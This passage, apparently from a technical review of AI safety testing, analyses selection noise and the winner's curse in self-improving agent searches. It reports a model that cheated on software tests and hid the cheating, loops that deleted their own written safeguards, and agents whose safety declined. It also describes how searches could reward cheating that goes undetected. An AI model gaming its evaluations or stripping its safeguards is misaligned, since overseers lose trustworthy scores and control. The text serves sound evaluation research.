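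Fidelity and coverage conflict when some risks are rare. Suppose there is room for 100 tests, and four kinds of risk make up 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent of the requests a system receives. A faithful set matches these proportions, so it has only one test of the rarest kind. If the system fails on 10 percent of such requests, that test has a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. With 25 tests of each kind, the chance that at least one reveals it rises to 93 percent.

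The even split measures the most common risk less precisely, because that risk now has 25 tests instead of 70. If the system also fails on 10 percent of those requests, the standard error of the measured rate grows from 3.6 to 6 percentage points. A team looking for unknown failures would probably accept the larger error, while a team estimating overall reliability would prefer the faithful set.

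Variety can also reduce fidelity. Real users often ask for the same thing in similar words, so a set that avoids near-duplicates gives unusual requests more weight than they have in actual use. If an archive stores many tests along with an estimate of how common each kind is, the team can draw a varied set to find faults and a representative one to measure progress.

### Failures found and failure rates

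A failing test shows that the system can fail in a particular way, provided the test is realistic and the failure is reproducible. Developers can start fixing the problem without knowing how often it happens in use.

The share of tests that fail is a poor measure of how often Apollo would cause a violation on the road. Apollo committed a violation in one of every 12 scenarios generated by µMOEA and one of every 62 generated by MOSAT. The difference reflects how well each search found dangerous scenarios.

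Estimating how often a system will fail in use requires data from that use. Suppose a search finds that a car sometimes fails to notice a cyclist hidden behind a van. If the car fails in 30 percent of randomly chosen simulations of that situation, and driving records show that the situation occurs once in 10,000 trips, this cause alone should produce about three failures per 100,000 trips. The total rate would be higher if the search had missed other causes.

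A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Pai and colleagues note that the variety of the starting requests and the available ways of changing them limit what their search can cover. Passing an old test set is also weak evidence that a repair works in general. *Jailbreak-Zero* reports that its method still worked against a model retrained to fix the risks found in an earlier round.

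Test sets found by search can also make comparisons between systems unfair. If a search against configuration B finds 40 tests that B fails, and C fails only 15 of them, C may look safer because nobody has searched for C's own weaknesses. Running the same search against both systems with the same budget would be fairer. But testers would still need a random sample of real requests to find out which system fails less often in use.

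## When the scores behind selection are wrong

So far the six configurations have had exact scores, but in a real search each score is an estimate from a limited number of tests. It can be wrong by chance. It can also measure the wrong thing, which more testing does not fix.

### Sampling error and lucky winners

Suppose a configuration truly resists 90 percent of attacks. Its score on 200 independent prompts has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. If a search tests 32 such candidates, each on its own 200 prompts, the highest score will on average be about 2.1 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will look about 4.4 points safer than it is.

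This overstatement, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates. With 1,600 equally safe candidates, roughly the number in Guo and colleagues' adapter search, it would exceed 6 points. It shrinks when candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that is equivalent to

overstatement = κe²/√(s² + e²),

where e is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (2.07 for 32). If the true scores vary twice as much as the measurement error, the overstatement falls from 4.4 points to about 2. The problem is therefore worst late in a search, when the candidates are nearly equal.

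Noise also hides dominance. Suppose X truly beats Y by 2 points on each of three objectives, and each score is near 90 percent and comes from a separate set of 200 prompts. The difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.0 points, so X scores higher on any one objective about 75 percent of the time. It scores higher on all three only about 42 percent of the time, and with five objectives, on all five about 23 percent of the time. Y almost never appears to dominate X, so in most of the remaining cases neither dominates the other and Y can join the front. Noise thus makes the front larger than the number of objectives alone would, and the extra members are there because they were lucky on at least one test.

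If B's true leads over E were 2, 2 and 3 points, B's scores would dominate E's in only about 39 percent of new rounds of 200 tests per objective.

NSGA-II can make scoring errors more harmful. A parent whose score is too high by chance keeps that score until someone tests the parent again, so the parent can outlast better offspring. Crowding distance also protects the candidates with the highest score on each objective, and those scores are the most likely to be too high by chance.

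When two candidates are scored on the same n prompts, the variance of the difference between their scores is (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of prompts on which their results differ and Δ is the true difference. If X and Y differ on 6 percent of prompts, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to 1.7 points, and X appears to dominate Y on three objectives about 67 percent of the time.

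### How misleading the winner's score can be

Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 generations. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop accepted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on a separate set of 600 questions. When the loop used 16 questions for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the separate set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

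GEPA's validation scores were also too high. With 16 validation questions, its apparent gain on TREC, a test of classifying questions, was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a test of classifying customers' banking queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

Misleading scores do not always lead to worse choices. With a budget of 2,250 runs, GEPA's real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation questions and 19.0 with 256. The smaller set let it build a pool of 91 programs instead of 9, which seems to have made up for the noisier scores. More validation questions did help the self-rewriting loops on TREC, by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, but gave no detectable benefit on mathematics problems.

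The scores in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) are also noisy. Three successive versions of the agent solved 44, 27 and 53 percent of the same 50 software tasks. The standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points, so chance could explain some of these swings. The reported improvement from 17 to 53 percent uses the highest of 16 scores. The last version scored 51 percent, so most of the improvement does not depend on picking the highest score.

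### Remedies and their costs

Kong and colleagues scored parents again on fresh prompts alongside their offspring. This removes the advantage of earlier luck but roughly doubles the evaluations per generation. Averaging old and new scores uses more of the data, but the lucky score stays in the average. If the first score was 4.4 points too high, the average would still be 1.1 points too high after three more rounds.

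Scoring on fresh questions each time can also let in harmful changes. On a reused set, an instruction with a lucky score is hard to replace, which can keep such changes out. Harmful changes are common, and after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of Hu and Tang's rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. They show mathematically that if all proposals are equally harmful, a loop that draws fresh questions each time keeps making the instruction worse, even though every change it accepts looks like an improvement. In the one setting where they tried fresh questions, with three runs, the final gain was no higher than with a reused set.

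Probabilistic dominance discards Y only if the probability that X dominates it is above some cutoff, such as 90 percent. If B's measured leads over E are the best estimates of its true leads, the probability that B dominates E is about 39 percent with 200 tests per objective, so E stays. This rule protects good candidates from unlucky test results but makes the front even larger. If one candidate has a true lead of 2 points over another on each of three objectives, each candidate would need about 1,500 separate prompts per objective for the scores to show dominance 90 percent of the time.

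Indifference thresholds keep the search from rewarding a chance difference of a point or two, but they also ignore small real losses, which can add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1 percent of safety compliance per generation leads to a total loss of about 40 percent after 50 generations. Comparing each candidate with the original system as well as with its parent would detect the accumulated loss.

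Stricter acceptance rules can reject real improvements along with false ones. On TREC, requiring a statistically significant gain reduced the real improvement from Hu and Tang's loops by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another. Loops that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

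A final test on held-out prompts gives an unbiased score for the system the search returns, though it does not improve the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. The typical error in the measured gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The final test stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between systems. If a decision maker compares ten equally safe finalists on 200 prompts each, the top scorer will again look about 3 points safer than it is.

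### Scores that reward cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

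| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Remove from the data | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding the cheating attempts also removes data from some of the most informative tasks. R&D World gives the resulting confidence interval as 13 to 11,400 hours and reports that METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

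METR was testing a finished model, but a search that counted cheating as success would select for cheating. Suppose agent P solves 60 percent of tasks honestly, and agent Q solves 45 percent honestly and cheats on another 30 percent. Q scores 75 if cheating counts and 45 if a detector catches every case. If the detector misses more than half of the cheating, Q still beats P. Over many generations, the search would then favour agents whose cheating is harder to detect.

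In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) took precautions against cheating when evaluating harnesses that models had rewritten for themselves. Xu added reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent had finished. A script then flagged suspicious runs, other agents checked them, and any run with confirmed cheating scored zero. Xu confirmed no cases, although GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the four models. The precautions may have prevented cheating, or the checks may have missed it.

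Learned scorers can also be exploited, including the classifier that Guo and colleagues used both to guide their adapter search and to evaluate its results. Updating a scorer during the search isn't necessarily safer. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots.

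A safety test that counts only blocked attacks rewards blanket refusal and doesn't measure how useful the agent remains. On AgentDojo, the harness in *EvoSafeHarness* and CaMeL, a defence designed by experts, both blocked every attack, so a search that measured only attack resistance would rank them equally. But the harness had a utility of 82.8 percent, twice that of CaMeL.

### Safeguards that the score leaves out

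Robeyns and colleagues chose the best version of their coding agent by the formula

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

with caps on cost and time and a penalty for running out of time. The formula has no term for safety, although the agent could edit its own oversight mechanisms. If it saved 30 seconds per task by dropping a permission check, U would rise by 0.025, as much as if its benchmark score had risen by 5 points.

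In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested how such safeguards disappear. They ran 411 self-improvement loops in two environments, one where an agent could misuse another person's login credentials and one where it could delete data still in use. The agent's instructions began with four written safeguards against the harm. In most loops, each generation proposed deleting one safeguard, and an acceptance rule compared the old and new instructions on a batch of tasks. If another safeguard still prevented the harm, the deletion caused almost no visible damage, so the decision depended on task success.

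In the credentials environment, deletions had little real effect on task success. A rule that accepted any apparent improvement still accepted 48 percent of them, mostly because of noise, and five of the six loops using it lost their protection against the harm. A significance test accepted 4 percent, and none of the six loops using it lost protection.

In the other environment, the researchers made one safeguard reduce task success, and the significance test stopped being reliable. When the safeguard reduced success by 15 points, all six loops that used batches of 20 tasks stayed protected, but all six that used batches of 40 lost protection. The larger batches made it easier to detect the gain from deleting the safeguard. Reducing noise can therefore make a search less safe if its score leaves out safety.

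So and colleagues also tried adding safety checks to the acceptance rule. The table covers six loops per rule in the credentials environment. The last column shows how often the final instructions led to misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, followed them.

| Acceptance rule | Loops that lost protection | Task success | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any apparent gain | 5 | 36% | 48% |
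| Any apparent gain, plus 120 harm tests | 0 | 44% | 21% |
| Any apparent gain, plus harm tests with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 37% | 4% |
| Significant gain | 0 | 39% | 0.4% |

The 120 harm tests kept the agent safe when it ran on the model used in the loop, but did not protect the backup safeguards that the weaker model needed. One remedy was to remove each safeguard in turn, which showed whether the others were sufficient. Another was to stop the loop from editing safety text. This worked in four runs, but it requires designers to know which text matters for safety.

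These loops deliberately proposed deletions, so they do not show how often ordinary searches remove safeguards. In three unmodified GEPA runs, all the credential rules survived word for word, but two of the final versions also gained an instruction to log in with stored credentials. With the weaker model, these two led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original instructions.

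### How much safety self-improving agents lose

Several studies have measured how safety changes when models self-improve without a safety constraint. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) applied two training methods to models from three families for 500 steps. Refusal rates fell from 96–99 percent to about 70–75 percent. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps and the rates then levelled off, unlike the steady 1 percent decline in the earlier calculation. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that safety declined in every model after training on self-generated data.

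Safety can decline even when the model's weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and reuse them later. They tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, and in all 21 comparisons harmful requests succeeded more often when agents used the stored lessons. On BrowserART, a benchmark for web agents, the success rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. For GPT-4o, it rose from 37 to 50 percent.

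In another version of the experiment, where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51 percent. Replacing the stored lessons with other text of the same length brought it back to 38 percent, so the content of the lessons seems to have caused the increase. The lessons taught agents how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. No model returned to its original level of safety with more experience. Adding lessons from refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse more innocent requests.

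*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving agents with matched non-evolving agents on 48 sequences of personal-assistant tasks. The evolving agents usually completed more tasks but had safety failures that the matched agents did not. The benchmark searches for tasks where only the evolving agent fails, so it shows that such failures exist but does not measure how common they are.

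These studies are evidence that safety can decline when nothing protects it, but none of them compared ways of choosing survivors, so they do not show which selection rule would prevent the decline.

### Persistence and rollback

Finding a failure does not necessarily remove it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make permission-checking programs cheaper to run. A program could save money by reusing a stored permission decision instead of checking again. The researchers then changed the authorisation rules so that a stored decision could become invalid without the program detecting it.

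Of 48 searches with archives, 22 kept an unsafe program when selection used the old scores, although each of the 22 archives contained a correct one. All 22 searches used GPT-5.6 Sol to edit the programs. After the archives were retested under the new rules and the searches continued with the updated scores, the standard tests found no unsafe programs, but independently written tests still found three. An archive can therefore preserve a failure as well as a good candidate, and designers need to retest it whenever conditions change.

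Rejecting unsafe proposals was not enough either. In 14 cases, the current program failed the tests along with both proposed replacements, so keeping it was also unsafe. Returning to the original program, which was correct in these cases, made all 14 safe, but a later rule change could make the original unsafe too. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested validated rollback, which restores an earlier program only if it passes the current tests and otherwise pauses the system.

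It also mattered whether repairs started from the failed version of a program or the original. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed version, compared with one after editing the original. The size of the effect depended on which language model did the editing.

In the main experiment, validated rollback and full testing of every candidate both produced fully correct programs that cost on average over 43 percent less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. The programs also had to complete all permitted work, so they could not pass as safe by refusing everything. These results come from controlled tasks with clear rules, and they depend on the tests being correct.

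### Whether more objectives prevent gaming

Additional objectives help when cheating on one score lowers another. *Evolution Under Fire* evolved a defensive harness that had to block attacks and preserve usefulness. On a model not used in the search, the harness cut the attack success rate from 32.1 to 0.9 percent. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 60.9 to 63.4 percent, so the harness was not blocking attacks by refusing every task.

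With Pareto dominance, however, one false score can be enough for a configuration to survive. Suppose a seventh configuration, G, resists only half of all attacks, but the safety scorer wrongly gives it 100 for attacks resisted. Its other measured scores are 60 for task success and 60 for benign requests answered. G appears to dominate D, and NSGA-II would keep A, F and G. An equal-weight sum would rank G sixth of seven. G would pass a safety floor of 75, but a floor of 70 on benign requests answered would remove it.

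Each additional scorer may add another flaw that candidates can exploit. If each scorer independently has a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 27 percent with three scorers and 65 percent with ten. Under Pareto dominance, a candidate can benefit from exploiting any one of these flaws. If every objective has a minimum score, the candidate also has to meet or fake each minimum.

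If designers treat two judges' safety scores as separate objectives, a candidate can earn a place on the front by fooling either judge. Using the lower score as the only safety objective means the candidate has to fool both. However, the lower of two unbiased scores with independent standard errors of 2.1 points is on average 1.2 points below the true value, and designers should allow for this when setting a safety floor.

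No experiment described here changed only the number of objectives and then measured gaming with an independent scorer. A direct test would run the same search with one safety judge, with two judges as separate objectives, and with the lower of the two judges' scores as a single objective. People would then review the survivors for gaming.
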